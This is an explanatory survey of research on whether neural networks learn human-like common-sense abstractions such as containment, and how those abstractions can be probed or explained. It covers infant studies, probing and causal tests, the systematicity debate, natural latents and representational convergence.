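# Can neural networks form abstractions as powerful as human common sense, and can those abstractions be explained?

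## What is a common-sense abstraction, and what would it mean for a network to have one?

An abstraction is a way of representing things that keeps what many cases share, drops the rest, and carries over to new cases. For example, a child applies the concept "inside" to milk in a cup, a grandmother in a room and a dot in a circle drawn on paper. The scenes differ in material, size and purpose, but each has something enclosed by a boundary. That shared feature is enough for the child to apply the word to a fish in a tank on first sight. Artificial neural networks, the computer programs behind image recognition and chatbots, also handle new cases. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether networks do so with abstractions like the child's, and about how far people can find and understand what the networks have learned.

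A concept is an abstraction treated as a unit of thought or computation, whether or not any language has a word for it. "Inside" is a concept, and so is an unnamed regularity that a network uses. A common-sense abstraction is one that ordinary people use without training, such as object, container, cause, goal or number.

Psychologists can test whether a child has the concept "inside" long before the child says the word. *What is moving where?* (Choi and Park, 2024) describes the usual method. An infant repeatedly watches examples of one relation, such as blocks going into boxes, until its looking time drops. The experimenter then shows it new objects, some in the same relation and some in a different one. If the infant looks longer at the different relation when all the objects are new, it has presumably stored the relation separately from the objects. By this measure, infants form an abstract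 category of containment at around six to seven months. Support (one thing on another) is harder for them to learn. In Choi and Park's own experiment, the 38 eight-month-olds split almost evenly into those who formed the category and those who did not.

Infants in the experiment who looked longer at a block going into a container might merely have noticed the hole. Eye-tracking counted against this explanation, since the two groups of infants paid similar attention to the hole. Much of the argument about neural networks is about shortcuts, which are rules, such as "look for a hole", that give right answers on the test cases without using the intended abstraction.

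Containment stays useful well after infancy. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* reports that the distinction infants make between one thing being in another and being behind it also affects adults' performance in low-level visual detection tasks. *The experiential basis of concepts* extends the idea from space to categories, proposing that a child who puts red balls in one box and blue balls in another is practising the scheme behind "this ball is red", in which the category is a kind of container.

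*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) argues that infants have at least six systems of "core knowledge", for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each system covers very different things. An object may be a car or a grape, and an agent may be a person or a hen. The systems count as abstract because they centre on properties that nobody perceives directly, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched or the intention behind an action. On Spelke's account, they work from birth, automatically and unconsciously. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that this treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution and leaves its development unexplained. If evolution supplies these abstractions, a network that starts from random numbers has to learn from data what infants never have to learn. But if infants build them out of early experience, a network might be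 able to form them too, given the right data.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) gives a longer list of human capacities, starting with intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. For example, a child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game assumes that the figure on the screen wants something, and this assumption determines much of what the child infers next. The paper adds three features of human learning: people build causal models of what they observe, compose new ideas from old parts (compositionality), and learn new tasks faster because of earlier ones (learning-to-learn). Lake and colleagues thought that the networks of 2016 still lacked many of these ingredients.

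### What happens inside a network

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of its link, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The units form layers, with a picture or text entering at the first layer and an answer coming out at the last. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations. If the layer has 4,000 units, its activations form a list of 4,000 numbers (a vector), which corresponds to a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions.

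Training sets the weights. For each example, an algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats a very large number of times. A language model learns in this way to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual amount of training text at trillions of tokens. If a network has a concept of "inside", the concept arose because it helped to reduce the error, not because anyone wrote it into the weights.

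Suppose a researcher shows a network a thousand pictures with a dot inside a curve and a thousand with the dot outside, records the activations of one layer, and averages each group. The arrow from one average to the other is a direction in activation space:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{inside}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{outside}}}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{inside}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{outside}}\|}$$

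If the "inside" pictures reliably lie further along $\mathbf{d}$, the layer encodes "inside" as a feature. Many researchers hypothesise that networks organise features along directions like this one. To check, they fit a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from the activations while the network stays fixed. They can also intervene by changing the activations during a run. If the network uses $\mathbf{d}$, adding a multiple of it to the activations for an "outside" picture should change the answer to "inside".

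### Three tests of having a concept

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) sets a low bar for a network to have a concept. The network needs certain abilities but doesn't need to be conscious. It has the extension of "cat" (the set of things that fall under the concept) if its activations distinguish cats from other things. It has some of the meaning if it also encodes relations to other concepts, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. Researchers check for these abilities with three tests, each of which supports a stronger claim about the inside of the network than the one before.

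The behavioural test is whether a network gives right answers on cases unlike those in training. *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos, Štih and colleagues, 2021) applied an unusually clean version of this test to the concept "inside". Networks had to label every pixel in a small black-and-white grid as inside or outside a generated closed curve, with no texture or recognisable objects. They could not memorise all the curves, because a 32 by 32 grid allows more than $10^{47}$ of them.

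Villalobos and colleagues first proved that ordinary architectures are large enough to solve the problem for any curve. One solution follows a straight ray from the pixel to the edge of the picture and counts how often it crosses the curve; an odd count means inside. Another, the colouring method, starts at the border of the picture, which must be outside, and spreads the label "outside" from pixel to neighbouring pixel until the curve blocks it. Then they trained networks on examples. The best scored close to 100% on new curves from the family they had practised on, and failed on other families. Even within a family, networks that had mastered shapes with few corners failed on shapes with more. Had the researchers tested only on the training family, they would have credited these networks with the concept. (The ARC puzzles, which ask for the hidden rule behind a few coloured grids, apply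 the same kind of test to reasoning.)

The information test checks whether a probe can read the concept from the activations. A good score means less than it seems to, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that researchers have drawn several conclusions from such scores, some better founded than others. The probe may be powerful enough to compute the concept itself, or the concept may be easy to read from the input. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, show how large the second problem can be. They gave eight language models engineering sketches in text form and probed for whether each sketch as a whole had too few geometric constraints, too many, or the right number. The probes scored between 0.72 and 0.74 (on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.33). But probes on untrained copies of the same models, with random weights, scored 0.68 to 0.69,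 so training accounted for little of the score.

A network can also pass the information test and fail the behavioural one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a language model was asked whether conclusions were valid and answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its eighteenth layer, trained only on other kinds of logical structure, still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. This means that, given one of each, the probe ranks the valid one higher 96% of the time. The fault was in the last step, where the model scored YES above NO for every conclusion, though by a wider margin for valid ones. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%.

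*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a harder-to-fix gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model answers. The test used sentences like "Mary promised John to leave", where the reader has to work out who is leaving. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the probe was right every time, but the model's answers scored 0.792. Reading the activations through the model's own output layer also gave 0.792, so a new threshold would presumably not help here.

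The causal test asks whether the activations that carry the concept produce the behaviour. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers whether two verdicts agree: "the first two inputs are the same" and "the last two inputs are the same". Two hidden units handle the first pair, computing

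$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0 when the inputs match, and exactly one of them is 1 when they differ. So "same" corresponds to $h_1 = h_2$, although neither unit encodes it alone.

For the input 0, 1, 0, 0, the answer is no because the first pair differs and the last pair matches. We can then run the network on 0, 0, 0, 0 and copy the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from that run into the original run. If these two units encode whether the first pair matches, the answer should change to yes, and it does, even though the input is still 0, 1, 0, 0. A probe could have found the pattern in $h_1$ and $h_2$, but only the intervention shows that the rest of the network depends on it.

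Philosophers also distinguish between carrying information and using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Jacqueline Harding's criteria, which require that activations bear information about a property and that the system use that information for the task. Harding also requires that activations be able to misrepresent, so that the account covers a network's mistakes as well as its successes. The paper drops this last requirement.

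On the engineering sketches, the models passed the information test but failed the causal one. Liang and colleagues also probed for relations between two parts of a sketch, such as parallel or tangent. This time training clearly helped, raising the score by 0.17 to 0.22, and probes reached 0.68 to 0.73 on the pairs used for comparison. When the models themselves had to name the relation, they scored 0.03 to 0.34, and some did worse than guessing (0.125). Pushing the activations along a difference-of-averages direction did not reliably steer the answers either, though the models might still use the information in a subtler way that a single direction would miss. Light retraining on only 400 labelled pairs substantially improved the answers of the three models that received it, so the gap can be narrowed.

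### What counts as an explanation

Having a concept and being explainable are separate properties. An explanation of a network must be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network really computes and doesn't just sound plausible. It must also be understandable to a person, and useful for predicting what the network will do on a new input or for correcting the network.

Geiger and colleagues give faithfulness an exact form. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler computation that the explanation claims it performs. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of $\mathcal{H}$, and let $\omega$ translate each intervention $i$ on the network into an intervention on $\mathcal{H}$. The explanation is faithful if, for every intervention that $\omega$ covers,

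$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change and then running the simple computation. The explanation therefore matches both what the network does and what it would have done if it had been changed. The difficulty is deciding which translations $\tau$ to allow. If any translation is allowed, however contrived, researchers can credit a network with far too many representations. Geiger and colleagues think this question is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

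People can also give a unit or direction a label that is easy to understand but wrong. They choose the label by looking at the inputs that activate the unit or direction most, and several labels may fit those inputs. In Räz's example, a unit that responds to aeroplanes may be tuned to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. The mistake would show only when the unit was tested on a tube like this that wasn't an aeroplane.

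Usefulness is a requirement because people want explanations for particular purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, and describes the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour.

The experiments on insideness show that whether a network has a concept and whether its units are easy to interpret are separate questions. In a network that failed on unfamiliar curves, one unit responded to close parallel lines and another to the gap at the centre of a spiral. These easily read features help to explain why the network failed, but neither of them is the concept "inside". Villalobos and colleagues then trained recurrent networks, which apply the same step repeatedly, on much smaller pictures. These networks labelled every pixel correctly in at least 80% of full-size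 pictures from each unfamiliar family, compared with under 40% for two of the three families after training on large pictures. Their step-by-step output showed the outside region spreading inwards from the border and stopping at the curve, which is the colouring method. But their activations did not match those of the solution that the researchers had derived by hand, so anyone searching the units for that pattern would have concluded that the concept was missing.

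Such misses are more likely in larger networks. Räz notes that a concept may be spread over many units and several layers, that one unit may respond to both cats and cars, and that some of what a network represents may be incomprehensible to people. One prediction is that models will become easier to understand as they improve, and then harder again.

### The argument over connectionism

The dispute is older than language models. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Their argument began with what they called systematicity, which means that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind stores thoughts as structured symbols, because both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. In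 a network, nothing guarantees that the pattern for "John loves Mary" has a part that stands for John, so a network might handle one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism therefore could not explain why no human mind is like that. They accepted that networks might be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

Connectionists answered with distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units encodes a concept. Geoffrey Hinton had shown in 1986, as Barez and colleagues recount, that networks can learn these from data. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, describe how Paul Smolensky used them to supply the missing parts. Multiply a vector for each role by a vector for whoever fills it, and add up the products:

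$$\text{lover} \otimes \text{John} + \text{beloved} \otimes \text{Mary}.$$

Swapping the fillers gives the other sentence. Smolensky conceded, though, that symbols provide systematicity more or less automatically, and that designing a network to have it takes ingenuity.

The newer reply is that large networks acquire compositionality through training. Griffiths and colleagues point out that language models combine ideas that probably did not appear together in the training text, and that about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early model, had a syntactic structure that no training sentence had. They add that people are less systematic than the argument requires, since beliefs about the world distort human judgements of logic too. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks still lack human-like compositionality.

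Goodale and Mascarenhas re-tested a small network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to the 1988 challenge. The network interprets made-up words for coloured discs and for operations on them, such as "repeat three times". Of 100 random test strings, it got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some and 25 under none. It could learn a word for repeating a disc two to eight times, the range in its training, but not a word for repeating it once or nine times. These are serious failures for a model presented as systematic, but they are weak evidence about large language models, whose training is far broader.

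Results like these may also fail to address the 1988 argument. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn defined systematicity as a property of representations. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences. A table listing all four would pass any behavioural test in that language, but it wouldn't explain why a mind that has one of the sentences should have the other three. Griffiths and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also want researchers to look inside networks that behave symbolically. Such networks might implement symbols, or they might work so differently that psychology should give up symbols. Griffiths and colleagues guess that the answer is somewhere in between.

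## Why might learning from data lead to the abstractions people use?

Nothing in a network's training procedure refers to human concepts. If a network still learns something like our concept of a chair, one possible reason is that its successive layers filter out the same details that people ignore. Another is that some regularities in the world are so useful for prediction that any good learner picks them up.

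### How layers remove irrelevant variation

Philosophers asked how experience could produce general ideas long before neural networks existed. *Origin of General Ideas* (Laurence and Margolis, 2012) reports that John Locke, writing in 1690, took abstraction to be the source of all such ideas. Locke recognized that every triangle anyone has seen has particular angles and sides, while the general idea has to cover every triangle. He concluded that the idea must be "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley mocked him for it. David Hume thought that people reason about particular triangles and let them stand for the rest, but he could not explain how the mind picks suitable examples and attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

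*Empiricism without Magic* (Buckner, 2018) argues that deep convolutional networks, which engineers use mainly for images, show how abstraction can work without anything mysterious. Abstraction is difficult because of differences in position, size, rotation and the like that don't affect what a thing is, which computer vision researchers call nuisance variation. Pixel by pixel, a cat seen from the front may look more like a dog seen from the front than like a cat seen from behind. Buckner uses the term "transformational abstraction" for the gradual process that reverses this, so that the two views of a cat become more similar to each other than the front views of the cat and dog are.

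Each round of the process has two main steps. First, the network slides a filter (a small grid of weights) over the image, and the filter gives a high number wherever its pattern occurs. Then a pooling unit takes the outputs from a few neighbouring positions and passes on only the largest. If a filter for vertical edges gives 0, 0.9, 0 and 0 at four neighbouring positions, the pooling unit passes on 0.9. If the edge moves one position to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, and the pooling unit still passes on 0.9. The next layer can therefore combine edges into corners without learning a separate corner detector for every exact position. Later layers combine corners into shapes and shapes into whole objects in the same way.

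Images of chairs occupy a region in the space of a network's activations. At the first layer, the regions for different categories are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer unfolds them a little, until a flat boundary can separate chairs from everything else. Buckner therefore defines abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given range of tasks, one representation is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require it to ignore.

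Recognizing chairs was once a standard example of what machines could not do. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. By the time Buckner wrote, convolutional networks could find them in a standard collection of everyday photographs with 50 to 70% accuracy, without having been given a definition of a chair. This kind of learning is not limited to vision. The Go program AlphaGo received board positions as symbols, and with its look-ahead search switched off it still won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the next-best programs.

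The network retains some of the information it ignores. Buckner cites 2016 work that found that information about an object's position and pose was most accessible in the deepest layers. A chair's position seems easier to represent once the network has represented the chair. This also helps with Hume's problem, because related networks can run the transformations in reverse and generate new chairs in chosen poses.

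The account doesn't fully explain why networks would match people. Pooling and shared filters build in a strong assumption that a thing's exact position doesn't affect what it is, so some of the agreement comes from the engineers' design. Buckner also doubts that convolution and pooling alone could discover number or logical validity, which stay the same under every possible rearrangement of the items. Networks also confidently mislabel adversarial examples, which are images with a little added noise that people barely notice. Buckner replies that the theory is about natural images. That is reasonable for a model of animal vision, but it leaves open whether a network's concept of a chair matches ours. Language models generally don't rely on convolution and pooling, so any agreement between their concepts and ours needs a more general explanation.

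### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) suggests that learning from data might lead to the abstractions people use because of how the physical world is structured. The hypothesis has three parts. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that many kinds of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

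A gear is made of a huge number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* offers chaos as one reason such summaries exist. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their starting positions grows until one can no longer predict where the balls will be. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box do not change, so only these are useful for predicting the balls' later effects. Similarly, billions of things might conceivably affect a sled's speed, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter needs to control perhaps a dozen.

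The three claims need different evidence. A reader's comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* summarises an early test of abstractability in a randomly connected network of variables. Two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared information along only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This supports abstractability but cannot test human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network. For that claim, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to how babies learn words. A baby needs only a handful of examples to learn a word, so it must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. This is good evidence that humans share abstractions with one another, but much weaker evidence about other learners.

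The original plan was to build a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. Researchers could then run it on the real world and see whether it found abstractions such as trees and cars. Most published progress since then has been in the mathematics.

### Natural latents and the translation theorem

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when a latent in one learner's model must also be present, in some form, in another's. Take two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over them if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires the parts to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

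$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Redundancy requires that either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

In practice, both conditions hold only approximately. The error in redundancy is how many bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ remain after seeing one part (a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty).

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and we treat the first 500 flips as $X_1$ and the last 500 as $X_2$. If the first half contains 350 heads, the bias is probably close to 0.70, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 500} \approx 0.02$. The second half will give nearly the same estimate, so the bias is approximately redundant. The bias also mediates between the halves. Seeing 350 heads in the first half is a good reason to expect about 350 in the second, but if we already know that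 the bias is 0.70, seeing the first half doesn't help us predict the second.

The approximation cannot be removed entirely, because no finite number of flips determines the bias exactly. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes it easier to recover, but mediation then becomes approximate instead, because the halves still share some information about whether a bias rounded to 0.7 is 0.66 or 0.74.

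Other latents fail one of the conditions. Let $\Lambda$ be the complete sequence of the first 500 flips. It mediates trivially, because once we know the first half, the second half can't tell us anything more about it. But $\Lambda$ isn't redundant, because we can't reconstruct it from the second half. Now let $\Lambda$ be the answer to "does this coin favour heads?". Unless the coin is nearly fair, we can get the answer from either half, so it is redundant, but it does not mediate. A coin that favours heads might land heads 55% or 95% of the time, so even when we know the answer, seeing one half still helps us predict the other.

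The main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. To see why, let $\Lambda$ mediate between the parts, let $\Lambda'$ be recoverable from each part, and suppose that we know $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda'$ could still take two values, then looking at $X_1$ would tell us which one it has. Since $X_2$ fixes $\Lambda'$ too, we would have learned something about $X_2$ from $X_1$. Mediation rules this out, so $\Lambda'$ can have only one value once $\Lambda$ is known. With approximate conditions, the remaining uncertainty has a limit:

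$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ are the errors in mediation and redundancy. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives the result in a few lines of algebra.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. They take $\Lambda'$ to be the more common side in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

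For translation, suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a latent that mediates between the parts, but they may have modelled the world in quite different ways. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediating latent Bob uses will determine it. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each of them mediates, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. When both learners use natural latents, each latent can be translated into the other.

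This is a strong result for so few assumptions, but it is about translation, not training. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about learning is more informal. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that mediates, so a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to compute it. It is also the largest quantity that is redundant, so a system with missing or unreliable inputs should tend to track it. Both pressures apply to neural networks, but that doesn't prove that a given network will learn a natural latent.

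### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that Alice and Bob already predict alike, which a network that relies on a shortcut can violate. The networks that learned to label the inside of a curve agreed with people on familiar families of curves but failed on others, so the theorem guarantees nothing about how they represent the unfamiliar ones. Bob's latent must also account for everything the two parts have in common. The theorem does not cover a learner that captures only some of the connection, even if its predictions are good enough for most purposes.

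A guaranteed translation may also be useless in practice. Suppose Bob stores the coin's bias after scrambling it with a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. No two biases give the same result, so his stored number still determines the bias. The scrambled and unscrambled versions are therefore equivalent in information theory, but Alice could not read Bob's in practice. Defenders of the hypothesis accept that the mathematics does not determine how a learner encodes its abstractions, and the encoding is most of the difficulty in finding human concepts inside a network with a simple probe.

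Which latents are natural also depends on how the system is divided into parts. In the coin example, if each flip counts as a part, the bias is no longer redundant, because one flip gives almost no information about it. The choice of parts can even make a natural latent disappear. For example, suppose two particles are both near position +1 or both near −1, each with a little independent noise. Their shared side is a natural latent over the two positions. But a physicist might just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass reveals the side, so nothing is redundant across these two variables.

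Defenders reply that physics is local, so separate regions of space are the obvious parts to use. This works for many everyday objects but is less convincing as a general rule, because physicists also use centres of mass, and a network's inputs need not be divided by region. A related complaint in the comments on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) is that colours close together in one colour scheme may be far apart in another, so there is no neutral way to say which things are similar. The information-theoretic approach has a better answer to this complaint, because relabelling the values within one part changes none of the quantities in the theorem, and only mixing the parts together changes them.

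Relations and numbers are harder to explain as natural latents. A gas has the same temperature throughout, so you can learn the temperature from any chunk of it. But if a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, you can't learn from the rug alone that there are three things. One could treat whole scenes as the parts, but then it is unclear why the number of things in one scene should tell us the number in another. "Inside" raises the same problem, since you can't learn from the milk alone or the cup alone that the milk is inside the cup. Natural latents seem to suit properties that many parts of a system share, and several of the common-sense abstractions that matter most here are not such properties.

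A given set of parts may also have no natural latent. Where examples do exist, researchers have usually started with a familiar quantity, such as the bias of a die, and checked that it qualifies. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to find one without knowing it in advance: draw new values for all the variables at once, each conditional on the others. The new values form an approximate natural latent. The method works in principle, but a list of resampled values is very different from a concept that a person would recognise.

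### Useful abstractions and unique ones

There may be many good ways to summarize the world, so machines may not learn the same abstractions people use. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished two claims. The "useful abstraction hypothesis" is that short summaries support good predictions. The "unique abstraction hypothesis" is that there is only one natural set of these summaries, so people and machines will use the same ones. The success of science supports the useful version. The commenter thought rival scientific schools counted against the unique version, since each school finds its own concepts productive.

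Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third, "reference" island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty with bird's-eye maps. Both groups had human brains and dealt with the same ocean, but they developed different concepts because they used different tools and methods.

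In reply, Wentworth argued that needs and values affect which abstractions a mind uses, but not which ones are available. An alien with no interest in the surface of the Earth may have no concept of a tree. If it does acquire one, it will be the same as ours, because there is no continuous range of concepts slightly different from "tree". He compared this to grouping points on a chart. Different algorithms may find six, three or two clusters and disagree a little about the edges, but they do not find every possible grouping in between.

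This answer preserves the hypothesis but weakens it. If many abstractions are available and a learner's choice among them depends on its purposes, then knowing that a network's concepts are natural tells us little about whether they match ours. The hypothesis is also more plausible for some concepts than for others. As noted in another comment, "tree" depends mainly on trees, whereas "justice" probably depends on human social instincts, which evolution produced by a long and partly accidental route. Without data about people, a network might never have a reason to form the concept of justice, however much it learned about the physical world.

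What counts as "far away" also depends on scale, since the speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not in another galaxy. *An Ontology of Representations* argues more broadly that present AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as it appears through human instruments and theories, and not on the structure of reality as such. This hardly affects whether networks share our concepts, because a network trained on human records is very likely to learn human categories. But it makes agreement between such networks and people poor evidence that the categories are natural.

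More conventional machine learning theory also relies heavily on properties of the data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* proves that, if classes are diverse enough, a learner can recover the hidden concepts behind its observations by comparing those classes, without assuming what type of concepts they are. If only some of the classes meet this condition, the guarantees are weaker and cover only some of the concepts.

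### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) approaches the same question through storage and retrieval. *Condensation*, a commentary on the paper, explains that Claude Shannon's information theory deals with how to encode a body of information when all of it has to be encoded. Eisenstat is interested in information that a reader will consult selectively. *Condensation and Relevance* compares his scheme to a library where the books are concepts and a card catalogue lists which ones to fetch for each situation.

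The coin shows how closely this is related to natural latents. Suppose a reader may want to know the first half of the flips, the second half, or both. One big book would force the reader to fetch everything every time. A separate book for each half would record the bias twice. A better arrangement has three books, one for the (rounded) bias $B$ and one for the remaining details of each half. In bits, the cost of fetching the first half is

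$$H(B) + H(X_1 \mid B) = H(X_1) + H(B \mid X_1),$$

and the cost of fetching both halves is

$$H(B) + H(X_1 \mid B) + H(X_2 \mid B) = H(X_1, X_2) + H(B \mid X_1, X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid B).$$

In each line, the first term on the right is the least any scheme could achieve, and the rest is waste. The term $H(B \mid X_1)$ is the error in redundancy. The last term, $I(X_1; X_2 \mid B)$, is the error in mediation, which is the information the halves still share once the bias is known. If the bias were a perfect natural latent, there would be no waste in any of the three books.

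According to *Elementary Condensation*, Eisenstat's main claim is that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it. The library picture also allows for books that only some questions need, so it suits a world with many overlapping concepts. But like Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, Eisenstat's approach starts from variables the agents already agree on, such as the readings of scientific instruments, so it has the same problem of how to choose the parts. There is also still no guarantee that training will lead a network to divide the data well.

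### Convergence without natural abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learners often agree but disputes the explanation. It compares their agreement to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both have to move quickly through water, not because nature contains a privileged fish shape. The similarity also depends on both having a backbone. Squid, which lack one, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. By analogy, learners should form similar abstractions when their pressures, data and scale are similar, and their abstractions may diverge when any of these changes.

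The most general reason is that abstractions save memory and computation. An apple has something like $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, but a handful of variables such as position and momentum are usually enough to predict what it will do. Because this saving is so large, the essay predicts that almost any learner, including aliens, would represent objects. It also predicts that aliens would have arithmetic and geometry, but would have "chair", "money" and "promise" only if they studied the Earth or learned from human data.

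The essay's best evidence comes from adversarial examples. An ordinary image classifier and a person agree about photographs of apples until someone adds noise that makes the classifier label them toasters. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several copies of each image at different resolutions and required the answers to be consistent across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. So a network could learn the human-like concept from ordinary images, but whether it did depended on a detail of its design. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that data alone determine which abstractions a learner forms. It also undermines the comparison with clusters that differ only slightly at the edges, because attackers exploit those small differences.

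One critic replied in the comments that the pressures that matter are close to universal, because every learner has to predict well and use its resources efficiently. If those two pressures are enough to produce agreement, the convergent view differs little from the natural one. The two views differ most over learners with senses, designs or aims unlike ours. The critic expected such learners to share many of our abstractions and to have some of their own, but doubted that they would share "good" in the human sense.

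## Do networks converge on one another's categories, and on ours?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that networks with different designs and training data will organise the world in similar ways. Researchers can test this without knowing what any unit in a network stands for. They give two networks the same items and check whether items with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. They can compare a network with people in much the same way, by asking people which of three objects is least like the other two.

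### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they become more capable because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's theory that the things people perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. A photograph of a beagle and the caption "a beagle on a lawn" are both partial records of one scene, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text should represent it similarly. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, summarise two of the proposed reasons for this convergence. One is that a network that does many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, since each must work for every task. The other is that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and do so more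 as they get larger.

Comparing activations number by number would be meaningless. One network's layer may have 768 units and another's 4,096, and even in networks of the same size, the twelfth unit of one has no particular connection to the twelfth unit of the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. Take $n$ pictures with captions, and give the pictures to vision network $A$ and the captions to language model $B$. For each item $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ other items whose activations in $A$ are closest to those of $i$, and define $N_k^B(i)$ in the same way. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

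$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

If four of the beagle picture's ten nearest neighbours are also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption, the beagle contributes 0.4.

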